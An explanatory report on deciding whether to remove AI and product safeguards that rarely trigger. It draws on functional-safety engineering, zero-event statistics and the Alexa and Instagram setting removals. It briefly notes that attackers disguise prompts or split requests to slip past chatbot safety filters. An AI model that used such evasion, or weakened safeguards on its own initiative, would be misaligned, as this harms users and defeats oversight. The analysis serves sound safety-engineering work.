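# Removing AI Safeguards Because They Are Rarely Triggered

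## Rarely triggered safeguards and the case for removing them

A safeguard is a function meant to prevent or limit harm. AI systems have many safeguards, and some almost never act. A filter for chemical-weapons requests may go months without a genuine hit, and a safety driver may ride thousands of miles in an automated car without taking the wheel. These safeguards still cost money every day, so the people who run them eventually ask whether they could do without them. Engineers in other industries would not accept a low number of activations by itself as a reason to remove a safeguard. They build protective functions for events that they expect less than once a year, and they have methods for specifying, testing and valuing such functions.

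### Kinds of safeguard and basic terms

An automatic filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes one for the chatbot Claude, in which smaller language models screen the conversations. Refusal training changes the model itself, as developers train it on examples until it declines requests such as writing working malware. A human supervisor watches the system and can take over, like the safety driver in a test car. A user setting, such as an option that keeps someone's chats out of a company's training data, protects only the people who switch it on. An operator can turn off a filter or a setting by changing the configuration, but removing refusal training requires further training.

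A demand is an occasion when a safeguard is needed, whether or not it responds. For a filter against requests for nerve-agent recipes, a demand is a request that would get a usable recipe out of the unfiltered model. An activation is any occasion when the safeguard responds. If the filter blocks a student's harmless question about pesticides, that is a false activation, meaning an activation without a demand. The demand rate is the number of demands per request, mile, hour or year. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard does not work when a demand occurs. The filter's log records correct and false blocks, but not the demands the filter missed.

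Deciding what counts as one demand on a language model takes some thought. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that a single prompt and response can count as one demand for a narrow service, while a task such as settling a billing dispute may run over several turns. Similarly, a user may spread one dangerous request over ten messages. Counting those messages as one demand or ten changes both the demand rate and the PFD, so whoever measures them has to use the same unit for both.

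Zhao also gives the PFD as a sum, for the simple case of a fixed system that always responds to the same input in the same way:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the share of demand x among all demands, and F(x) is 1 if the safeguard fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. The PFD therefore depends on who sends the demands. Suppose a filter stops every plainly worded request and misses every disguised one. If 10% of demands are disguised, its PFD is 0.1. If attackers learn to exploit this and half of the demands are disguised, the PFD rises to 0.5, even though the filter is the same.

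### Low-demand safety functions in engineering

Process plants, railways and machine builders have long relied on safety functions that are idle most of the time, such as a valve that cuts the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety functions. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on the standard, distinguishes three modes of operation. In low-demand mode, a function is called on less than once a year on average, and in high-demand mode, once a year or more. In continuous mode, it runs as part of normal operation.

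Sources differ slightly on the limit. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) defines low demand as no more than one demand a year. The IEC data dictionary's entry *mode of operation (SIL)* (2025) adds that demands must come no more than twice as often as proof tests. Engineers respond to rare demands with these tests, which create artificial demands on a schedule, because an idle device can break without anyone noticing. Carrone's *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that proof tests can reveal hidden failures but cannot prevent them.

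The standard sets four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a permitted range for the average PFD. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists these ranges with the matching risk reduction, which is 1 divided by the PFD.

| Integrity level | Average PFD in low-demand mode | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
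| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A function that fails on one demand in five would not meet even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL). Carrone calculates that SIL 4, the highest level, allows at most one failure in 10,000 years for a function that faces one demand a year, and he considers that figure to be at the very limit of what anyone can test.

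AI safeguards fit this scheme only in part. A filter on a busy chatbot may well face more than one demand a year, even for a rare harm, which would put it in high-demand mode. In that mode, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead of the PFD. Lundteigen's table allows fewer than 0.00001 per hour at SIL 1, or fewer than one in about 11 years. Software adds a difficulty because it does not wear out at random as a valve does. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that developers of safety software therefore use more rigorous development methods to reach higher SILs, instead of relying on measured random failures as hardware engineers do.

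The larger gap is deliberate attack, for which the IEC 61508 series sets no requirements of its own beyond those on the analysis of hazards and risks. The published edition of the standard's main part dates from 2010. IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on a third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as its expected publication date. Unlike a pressure surge at a valve, some of the people who send a chatbot dangerous requests look for a way around its safeguards, and more of them may try once they learn that a filter has been removed.

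### How much harm a safeguard prevents

Lundteigen calculates the rate of hazardous events by multiplying the demand rate by the safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD). With one demand a year and a PFD of 0.005, a hazardous event occurs once in 200 years on average. Without the safeguard, it would occur once a year on average. The safeguard's value is therefore the 0.995 events it prevents a year, which is the demand rate multiplied by (1 − PFD).

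This holds only if nothing else stands in the way. For a system with several layers of protection, Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of every layer in turn. Taking a layer away amounts to setting its failure probability to 1. Subtract the event rate with the layer from the rate without it, and what remains is the demand rate, times the chance that all the other layers fail, times the chance that this one works. Jahanian also treats risk as frequency times severity, so the last factor is the loss:

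harm prevented per year = demand rate × probability that the safeguard succeeds where nothing else would × loss per event

Suppose two demands arise each year, the other protections miss one in ten, the safeguard stops 90% of the ones they miss, and each event that gets through costs $5 million. The safeguard then prevents 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $5 million, or $900,000, of harm a year.

Jahanian allows multiplying 0.1 by 0.9 only where the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating event. If one disguised prompt gets past both the model's refusal training and the filter, the 90% that testers measured on ordinary demands is too high for the cases that matter. They would have to measure the filter on the demands that all the other layers miss.

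An activation count supplies none of the three factors directly. For a safeguard that sees every demand, the expected count is:

activations per year = demand rate × (1 − PFD) + false activations per year

One correct activation a year can mean that a safeguard was needed once and worked, or that it was needed ten times and failed nine. Zero activations can mean that it was never needed or that it has stopped working. The count also doesn't measure how much loss each event would cause, or whether another protection would have stopped the same event.

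The intuition that rare things matter little still has some merit. Zhao cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each became active on average only once in about 5,000 years. In Zhao's example, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that becomes active every five years lowers it by 0.2. An engineer with limited time should fix the five-year fault. By the same logic, a safeguard against events that happen once in 5,000 years prevents very few of them.

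The reasoning is sound about how often failures occur, and it settles the matter when all failures do about the same amount of harm. Zhao distinguishes reliability, which concerns how often a service fails, from safety, which concerns intolerable harm. One rare event can outweigh thousands of common ones. The number of users also matters. If the 5,000-year figure is for one installation, then 5,000 installations will together encounter the fault about once a year.

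### The case for removal

Keeping a safeguard that prevents little harm is wasteful, and its drawbacks are easier to document than its benefits. The clearest drawback is extra computation. Sharma and colleagues report that the first version of the Claude filter added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. That increase applies to every request, including the overwhelming majority that have nothing to do with weapons. A filter also adds delay if it waits for the complete answer before releasing any of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that avoids this delay by scoring the text in batches while the model is still producing it.

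Safeguards can wrongly block users, and the operator's accounts may not show this harm. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' later filter flagged 0.05% of queries during a month in shadow mode, running on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Their comparison with the older 0.38% overstates the improvement, because their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries. Both of their figures include correct refusals, so the rate of wrongly refused queries could be lower. At ten million queries a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals daily.

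Maintenance is a continuing expense. Staff have to test a rarely triggered safeguard because real events seldom show whether it works, and Carrone warns that testing too often introduces human errors. A filter against misuse also needs new training data as attackers change their methods.

Finally, additional functions make a system more complex, and complexity can cause failures. Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A number too large for its 16-bit format shut down the active guidance unit. The identical backup had stopped one data cycle earlier for the same reason, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. The investigators recommended that no software function run during flight unless the flight needs it, which is a good argument for removing unneeded code. But Carrone also lists a missing safeguard among the causes, because the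 software protected some number conversions against bad values but not the one that failed. The accident is therefore also a reason to keep protections that look superfluous.

Some of these drawbacks come from a safeguard's design, and a better design can reduce them. Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses very little computation, a probe that reads the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second, more compute-intensive check. The computing overhead fell to 3.5% of the older design's, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the remaining overhead is about 1% additional computation. An operator who finds a filter too expensive can therefore consider redesigning it, as well as keeping it unchanged or removing it. If no cheaper design exists and the safeguard prevents little harm, removing it is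 sensible. Jahanian makes a similar point about integrity levels, that overestimating the risk leads to needless cost and underestimating it compromises safety.

### A filter to decide about

Consider a hypothetical company that runs a chatbot with a filter for one severe harm. Its managers have these figures:

- The chatbot receives 10 million requests a day.
- In the past 90 days the company has confirmed no true activation of the filter.
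- The filter catches 80% of demands, which is a PFD of 0.2.
- It blocks 0.05% of harmless requests.
- It costs 2 million dollars a year to run.

The 80% must come from test prompts, since live traffic has supplied no confirmed case. The managers have no figure for the demand rate, for the loss per event, or for the share of demands that the model's refusal training would stop anyway. Those are the quantities that the formula needs. Their decision runs through five steps, in this order:

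1. Find out why the filter is quiet. Demands may be absent, the filter may be missing them, or another protection may be stopping them first.
2. Work out how high the demand rate could still be, given the exposure (the number of requests over which the company counted activations). This takes confidence limits and, for a language model, a forecast of rare failures at full scale.
3. Check which other protections cover the same failures, and whether a common-cause failure, one cause that defeats several protections at once, could disable them together with the filter.
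4. Weigh the harm prevented against the running cost and the blocked users, with a break-even calculation for the factors that nobody can measure.
5. Run an ablation test, which compares the system with and without the filter on the same inputs. If the result favours removal, withdraw the filter in stages, with a reinstatement trigger: a condition, fixed beforehand, that brings it back.

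## Finding out why a safeguard is seldom used

The managers of the hypothetical chatbot company have confirmed no true activations of their filter in 90 days. Their next step should depend on why the filter is seldom used, and the table lists seven possible reasons.

| Reason for low use | Observation that would reveal it | Implication for removal |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is rare | The safeguard stops test inputs, and a separate search of the traffic finds few demands or none | Removal may be sensible, unless a single event would do very great harm |
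| An earlier protection catches it | Dangerous inputs show up in the earlier protection's log and never reach this safeguard | Removal depends on how well the earlier protection works alone, and on whether it will stay in place |
| The safeguard deters attempts | Attempts fell when people learned of the safeguard, or are more common on similar services without one | Removal would raise the demand rate, so the present count understates the safeguard's value |
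| Its detector is broken or its threshold is too high | Test inputs get through, or genuine demands turn up just below the threshold | Repair or adjust the safeguard, then start a new count |
| Nobody logs the activations | The safeguard blocks a test input and no record appears | Repair the log, then start a new count |
| Users cannot find it or never had the offer | Few users are eligible, the setting is several menus deep, or uptake rises after an on-screen offer | Low uptake is weak evidence of low need; offer the setting properly before deciding |
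| The hazardous conditions have not yet arisen | The period of the count contains none of the conditions that the safeguard is for | The count applies only to past conditions; keep the safeguard wherever the new ones could occur |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The hazard a filter is meant to catch may be rare, and the filter may also miss half the cases that occur.

### Working through the reasons for a quiet filter

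The company can test some of these explanations with figures it already has. At about 5,000 wrong blocks a day, the filter has blocked some 450,000 requests in 90 days, so it is running and its blocks are being recorded. But a block becomes a confirmed true activation only when a person reads the request and judges it dangerous. Suppose 50 of the 450,000 blocked requests were dangerous, and reviewers read a random 2,000. They would have about an 80% chance of finding none of the 50. The managers should ask how many blocked requests anyone has read before they conclude that dangerous requests are absent.

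The threshold is also fairly easy to check. A filter of this kind typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a set value. Staff can read a sample of requests that scored just below that value, without blocking anyone else. If they find requests the filter should have blocked, the threshold is too high. This check can miss well-disguised requests, because the filter may have given them very low scores. To find those, staff need deliberate test inputs or a search of the traffic with a different tool.

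Where the filter sits partly determines whether an earlier protection hides the hazard from it. A filter that checks only the model's answers will not trigger when refusal training has already made the model decline. A filter that checks users' requests may block many that the model would have refused anyway. These blocks look like successes in the log, but they are false activations because the filter was not needed. To count true demands, staff have to run the blocked requests through the model without the filter, in a closed test, and check its answers. Even if the model refuses them all, the result holds only for that version of the model. The maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine removed hardware interlocks and relied on software instead, but those interlocks had hidden software faults in an earlier machine.

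Deterrence is harder to observe, because people who decide against an attempt leave no record, but it can greatly change the estimate of how many events a safeguard prevents. Suppose the filter is the only protection, attackers make two serious attempts a year while it is in place, and it stops 80% of them. If attackers would make 40 attempts a year without the filter, removing it would raise the number of successful attempts from 0.4 to 40. The filter therefore prevents 39.6 events a year, although it blocks only 1.6 attempts. The company cannot directly measure the 40. It can look at similar services without a filter, or at its own traffic before and after it announced the filter, though other things may have changed at the same time.

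The last row of the table matters for a chatbot even when 90 days of traffic seem to cover every kind of request, because demands depend on the model as well as on the users. A model too weak to produce a working recipe creates no demands, whatever people ask it. When the company replaces that model with a more capable one, the same requests may immediately become demands, so a count of activations from the old model is poor evidence about the new one.

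### Uptake of a user setting

For a setting that people switch on themselves, companies usually cite uptake, the share of users who have it on. Uptake differs from both the demand rate and the number of activations. Someone who turns on encryption for a chat protects every message in it, whether or not anybody tries to read them. A demand arises only when somebody, such as a hacker, a company employee or a prosecutor with a court order, would otherwise have read or obtained the messages. The user may never learn of the demand.

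Uptake shows how many people the setting covers, but the harm it prevents also depends on how many demands each of them faces. People who look for a privacy setting probably have more reason than most to want one. If 30,000 users have it on and each faces 100 times the average risk, together they face as many demands as 3 million average users. The uptake figure doesn't measure that risk, which may be no higher than average if these users simply enjoy exploring menus.

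Amazon and Meta have each removed such a setting, citing low use. In both cases, the most relevant row of the table is the one about users who cannot find a safeguard or were never offered it.

### Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

Amazon's Echo speakers wait for a wake word, usually "Alexa", and then record the command. Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, explains that the recording normally goes to Amazon's cloud, where greater computing power makes it easier to match the command to an action. The "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting kept the audio in the speaker. According to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*, the speaker transcribed the command itself, sent the text to Amazon and deleted the audio, so Amazon still learned what the user had asked for.

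*Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, a blog post that quotes Amazon's help page, shows that even with the setting on, audio still went to the cloud for calls, messages and announcements. Users who turned it on also lost several functions, including live translation. Some people may have found the setting and decided against it to keep those functions.

The setting probably dated from early or mid 2022, based on archived help pages cited in Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage* (2025). On 14 March 2025, Amazon emailed users who had it turned on to say that it would end on 28 March. Boing Boing's *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI* (2025) reproduces the email's main passage, in which Amazon gives as its reason that it is adding generative AI features that rely on the processing power of its cloud. The passage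 contains no usage figure. Boing Boing and the Consumer Action Taskforce both describe the purpose as training AI, but the passage is about processing requests.

SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon told the press that under 0.03% of customers used the setting. The company added that it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work well with generative AI. Low use was therefore one of two stated reasons, so it would be inaccurate to cite the case as a removal for low use alone.

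Amazon's customers could still stop it from saving their recordings after processing, and Amazon automatically moved everyone who had used the old setting to that option. TechRadar points out that most Echo devices never had the processing power for the old setting, and that voice services such as ChatGPT's also process speech in the cloud. Someone who valued the old setting because it kept Amazon from archiving their voice lost fairly little.

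However, the remaining option became less attractive at the same time. Reid notes that anyone who chooses it now loses Voice ID, which tells members of a household apart and gives each their own calendar. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist interviewed in WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, objects mainly to the lack of transparency about what happens to the recordings. He says other designs, such as Apple's more selective use of the cloud, leave users more control.

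Amazon's technical reason is only partly convincing. Iqbal and TechRadar agree that a smart speaker cannot run a large AI model, but the old setting did not require it to. The speaker sent a transcript to the cloud, and a language model can work from a transcript. If Amazon had kept the setting, its new assistant, Alexa+, would have lacked information carried only by the audio, such as tone of voice, which TechRadar thinks it may use to interpret requests. Amazon would also have had to maintain the transcription software on ageing devices. These are real drawbacks, but they show that the setting was inconvenient for Alexa+, not that it was incompatible.

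### The denominator problem

Amazon's 0.03% is a share of all its customers, including those who could not have used the setting. SecurityWeek reports that it worked on only three device models, and only for customers in the United States whose devices were set to English. The share that bears on whether people wanted it is the share among those who could choose:

uptake among eligible customers = uptake among all customers ÷ share of customers who are eligible

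If 5% of customers owned an eligible Echo, the 0.03% of all customers who switched the setting on would be 0.6% of those who could choose it, or 20 times the published figure. Not all eligible customers would have known about the setting. If only one in ten did, 6% of those who knew would have switched it on. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. All the shares are hypothetical, and each result is an upper limit because Amazon said "less than 0.03%".

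| Share of customers who were eligible | Uptake among eligible customers | Uptake among those who knew, if one in ten did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 3% | 30% |

Nobody outside Amazon can say which row is most accurate. TechRadar counts almost two dozen Echo models but does not know how many people own the three in question. The list of models is also uncertain, because SecurityWeek and TechRadar name the fourth-generation Echo Dot, while the help page in the blog post lists the fourth-generation Echo, a different speaker. The help page adds six models that could use the setting through a more capable device on the same home network. These increase the number of eligible devices, but probably not the number of eligible customers, since each household still needed one of the three.

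Even with the corrected denominator, only 0.6% of eligible customers used the setting. But the correction shows how much of the low figure came from Amazon's decision about who could have the setting, which has no bearing on whether customers cared about it.

The right denominator depends on the question. Someone estimating how many people will complain about the removal needs the total number of users, which the percentage doesn't show. If Amazon had 100 million Alexa customers, 0.03% would be 30,000 people. Reid cites Amazon's claim to have sold more than 500 million Alexa devices, but a household can own several and many may no longer be in use, so the number of customers is unknown.

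Automatic filters have the same problem when they cover only part of the traffic. If a filter checks only English text, and 5% of 10 million requests are in English, three activations are a rate of three in 500,000 rather than three in 10 million.

### End-to-end encryption on Instagram

Instagram's encryption protected the privacy of messages and did not guard against AI failures. The case is useful here because Meta, Instagram's owner, gave low use as its only reason for removing the encryption.

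End-to-end encryption means only the people in a conversation can read it. According to PPC Land (2026), which draws on Instagram's help pages, each device in the chat holds a special key, the sender's device locks the message, and only a device with a matching key can unlock it. Meta carries the message but cannot read it. A participant could still report abuse by sharing messages with the company.

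Meta had planned more than an optional setting. In 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to build private, encrypted messaging across the company's apps. Meta said in a 2023 letter that it would bring default encryption to Messenger that year and to Instagram "shortly afterwards", according to an open letter from human rights organisations published by Fight for the Future (2026). Meta began adding default encryption to Messenger in December 2023, but Instagram got it only as an option.

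Instagram's end-to-end encryption option was hard to find. Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* reports that it was available only in some areas and that users had to turn it on separately for each chat. According to PPC Land, they had to open a conversation, tap the other person's name, choose "Privacy and safety" and then choose encryption, which started a second thread with the same person. Platformer's *Why Meta is retreating from encryption* adds that Meta never advertised the option inside the app, and that the article's writer still didn't have it when Meta announced its removal.

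Meta gave its reason on 9 March 2026, in a note added to a company post, Su's *Testing End-to-End Encrypted Backups and More on Messenger* (2022). It wrote that "very few people" were opting in, and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp, which it also owns. Meta gave no number and did not answer Platformer's follow-up questions. It removed the option on 8 May 2026.

The best argument for Meta is that the people affected could use WhatsApp instead. WhatsApp has encrypted every chat by default since 2016, which protects users better than a setting they must remember to switch on for each conversation. Keeping the option on Instagram also took work, although Meta does not mention this in its statement. The steering committee of the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), which opposes the removal, accepts that running encrypted and unencrypted systems side by side creates engineering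 problems, and that developers have to rebuild functions such as media sharing to work with encryption.

WhatsApp is a substitute only for people who can move their conversation there. Platformer observes that activists, journalists' sources and members of other vulnerable groups often first meet on Instagram. They may not want to exchange phone numbers with a stranger before they can talk safely. The upkeep argument has also weakened somewhat, because Meta is still investing in Instagram messaging. Its *Introducing Direct* (2026) announced a separate messaging app from Instagram in November. Clubic's *Encore une messagerie chez Meta ?* notes that the announcement contains nothing about encryption. Meta may still have good reasons to think encrypted messaging costs more to develop than it is worth.

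Most critics focus on Meta's inference from low uptake. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, argues that few people will use any feature that is off by default, hard to find and missing in many regions, so the low figure results from Meta's design and is weak evidence of what users wanted. EFF, a digital-rights group, makes the same point about the steps needed to switch the feature on. This objection to Meta's reasoning is sound, but it does not show that many people would have used a better-designed option. High uptake with the feature on by default would not show that either, because most people leave defaults alone whether or not they care about them.

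The coalition and *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* (2026), a guide for advocates for victims of domestic violence, both argue that the protection mattered greatly to a few. Survivors sometimes disclose abuse in private messages, which could later reach an abuser or a court. The guide acknowledges that platforms may detect some kinds of exploitation better with less encryption. It also warns that survivors have tended to assume that their Instagram messages were private. For most of them that assumption was already wrong before May, because their chats were end-to-end encrypted only if they had switched encryption on. The removal took protection away from those who had, and nobody has published how many there were.

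### Other possible motives for ending the encryption

Meta was under pressure from people who considered encryption a danger. According to Platformer, Meta staff predicted in internal documents from a lawsuit that default encryption would cut the company's reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children by 65%. *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Brian Long, the head of a security company, as saying that encryption stops safety teams from warning people about scams. A spokesperson for Australia's online safety regulator told Information Age that encryption without suitable safety measures can prevent child sexual exploitation from being identified (*Instagram ditches end-to-end encryption*).

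The 65% prediction was about encrypting everyone's messages. If very few people had opted in to encryption, ending the option gives Meta access to very few additional chats, so the gain in detection should be small. The gain could be larger if abusers were especially likely to choose encryption. But anyone who argues this accepts that a small group of users can include a high proportion of important cases, which is also the critics' point about survivors. Public evidence does not show what share of the users were abusers or survivors.

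Enforcement of the US Take It Down Act began on 19 May 2026, eleven days after the encryption ended. The Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. Long thinks encryption makes such laws harder to comply with. But participants in an encrypted chat could report its contents to Meta, so Meta could have acted on some removal requests despite the encryption. Sifaoui says nobody has established whether the timing was deliberate.

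### What public evidence can settle

Outsiders can use detailed help pages and press reports to confirm how the companies designed and offered the two settings, but they mostly cannot confirm how many people used the settings or why the companies removed them. The table lists the disputed claims and the record that would resolve each one.

| Claim | State of the public evidence | Record that would settle it |
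|---|---|---|
| Many users never had the choice | Settled for both settings | None needed |
| Very few people used the setting | Plausible for both; Amazon gives a ceiling and Meta gives no figure | Number of people with the setting on, and number eligible |
| Poor design kept uptake low | Likely, but nobody has measured the size of the effect | Uptake in a random group of eligible users who receive an on-screen offer |
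| Low use was the real reason for removal | Unsettled; Amazon gave a second reason, and Meta had other possible motives | Internal papers from the time of the decision |
| A few people lost an important protection | Plausible; no count of them exists in public | A survey of the people who had the setting on |
| Ending encryption will expose more abuse | Unsettled; the known prediction concerned default encryption | Abuse cases found in chats that were previously encrypted |

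The companies hold most of these records or could easily create them. An on-screen offer would have been the most informative test of the low-use argument. Meta could have shown a random 10,000 eligible users a short explanation with a button to turn encryption on, and compared them with 10,000 who saw no offer. If 20 people in the first group had accepted, that would have been good evidence that few users wanted the option, but if 2,000 had accepted, the low use would have been a reason to improve the menu.

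A survey would also have been easier for an optional setting than for an automatic filter, because the company can identify everyone who switched the setting on and will lose its protection. A company that removes a filter does not know in advance whom it will expose to harm. With an optional setting, the company can ask users what they use it for, give them time to find an alternative, and move them to the nearest remaining protection. Amazon did the last of these. Meta told affected users how to download their encrypted chats, but Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026) reports that the company had not explained what would happen to chats that nobody downloaded.

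## What a low count of activations can prove

Suppose the managers of the hypothetical chatbot company have considered the reasons a filter might not activate and still trust their count of zero. They now need to know the highest demand rate consistent with that count. A short calculation gives this upper limit, which is higher than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no event in all n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given such a quiet run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

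(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients and credit the formula to Hanley. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the risk of death is below 3%. The 95% means that if the risk were higher, 100 operations without a death would have been less than 5% likely. It does not mean the risk has a 95% chance of being below 3%.

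The chatbot handled 900 million requests in 90 days with no confirmed true activation. The upper limit on the rate is therefore 3 in 900 million, or one per 300 million requests. At 10 million requests a day, there could be up to about 12 true activations a year. The filter catches only 80% of demands, so 12 activations would mean about 15 demands a year, of which about three would get past the filter.

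More traffic would not lower these yearly figures. If the chatbot handled ten times as many requests, the limit per request would fall to a tenth, but each year would contain ten times as many requests. At a steady volume, T years without an event give a limit of 3/T events a year. The company would need three years without a true activation to show that true activations happen at most once a year, and 30 to show that they happen at most once a decade.

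### Limits for one, two or three events

The calculation also works when the count is low but not zero. If events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing k events or fewer is

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for m gives the upper limit. The table applies it to the filter.

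| Confirmed true activations in 90 days | 95% upper limit on the expected number in 90 days | Limit per year | Demands per year if the filter catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 26 | 32 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 31 | 39 |

One confirmed activation in 90 days suggests a rate of about four a year, but the data are also compatible with 19 a year. When counts are this low, the difference between no activations and one matters less than people tend to assume.

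Each of these limits is close to the worst rate that the record allows, and the true rate is probably lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose the managers multiply 15 demands a year by a similar upper limit on how often refusal training fails. The product is right only if both quantities are near their worst values at once, which is much less likely than either alone.

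*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. A new filter with one quiet month has an upper limit three times as high as an old filter with three quiet months, even if the same number of people attack both. A company that compared the two limits might spend its money on the wrong filter. The paper advises being candid instead of conservative, which means using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. The rule of three is still useful for correcting anyone who treats zero events as zero risk.

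### How many miles without a death

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in a report from the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

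Testing the rate of a more frequent event takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But all these figures assume a perfect record. By their formula for imperfect records, a single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers is harder still. If their death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles. If it were only 5% lower, the test would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone and also need other methods, such as simulation and focused tests of hardware and software.

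Critics have disputed details of Kalra and Paddock's calculations, but neither criticism below changes the order of magnitude of the 275 million miles. The blog Driverless Future argues that the right unit is the fatal crash, because one crash can kill several people, and calculates 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car industry models used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. That objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock took from the binomial distribution. They used the normal approximation for larger totals and advised against it below about 30 expected events.

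A short record is also no evidence that a car is dangerous. A car with 50 million miles and no deaths may be much safer than a human driver, but the mileage is too low to show it. Similarly, 15 demands a year is only the upper limit consistent with the chatbot's record, and the true number may be zero. Kalra and Paddock could use human drivers as a benchmark, but the chatbot company has no equivalent and must decide for itself what rate of weapons requests it would accept.

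### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation requires much lower failure rates than road traffic. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test for rates this low. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, one copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

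Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could avoid the wait by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to published data on one program and found that the program would need 23 bug fixes to become reliable enough. The last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent bugs appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

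Testing takes much less time when a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can supply them quickly. Butler and Finelli show that a system with one input a day, which testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million years. With one input a month, it would need 16 days. They exclude such slow systems because their subject is software that runs continuously, but a rarely triggered filter is a slow system in this sense. Testers can send it thousands of artificial demands in an afternoon. If it stopped 3,000 independent test prompts without a miss, the rule of three would put its probability of failure on demand below 0.001, provided the prompts resembled what real attackers send.

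The company can't speed up measurement of the demand rate in the same way, because that rate depends on how often people try to misuse the chatbot. It can only wait and count the attempts. Testing can therefore show fairly quickly whether a filter works, but not whether anyone will need it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a Bayesian route. Bayesian statistics treats the unknown failure rate as something about which an observer has degrees of belief, and updates those beliefs as data arrive. The starting beliefs are called the prior. Littlewood and Strigini first take an observer with almost no opinion, who gives equal weight to every possible rate. After a period t₀ without failure, this observer's probability of going a further period t without one is

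t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If all rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, then after any quiet period there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be quiet. For the filter, 90 quiet days would give a 50% chance of another 90 and only a 20% chance that the whole next year will be quiet. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since it gives very high rates as much weight as low ones.

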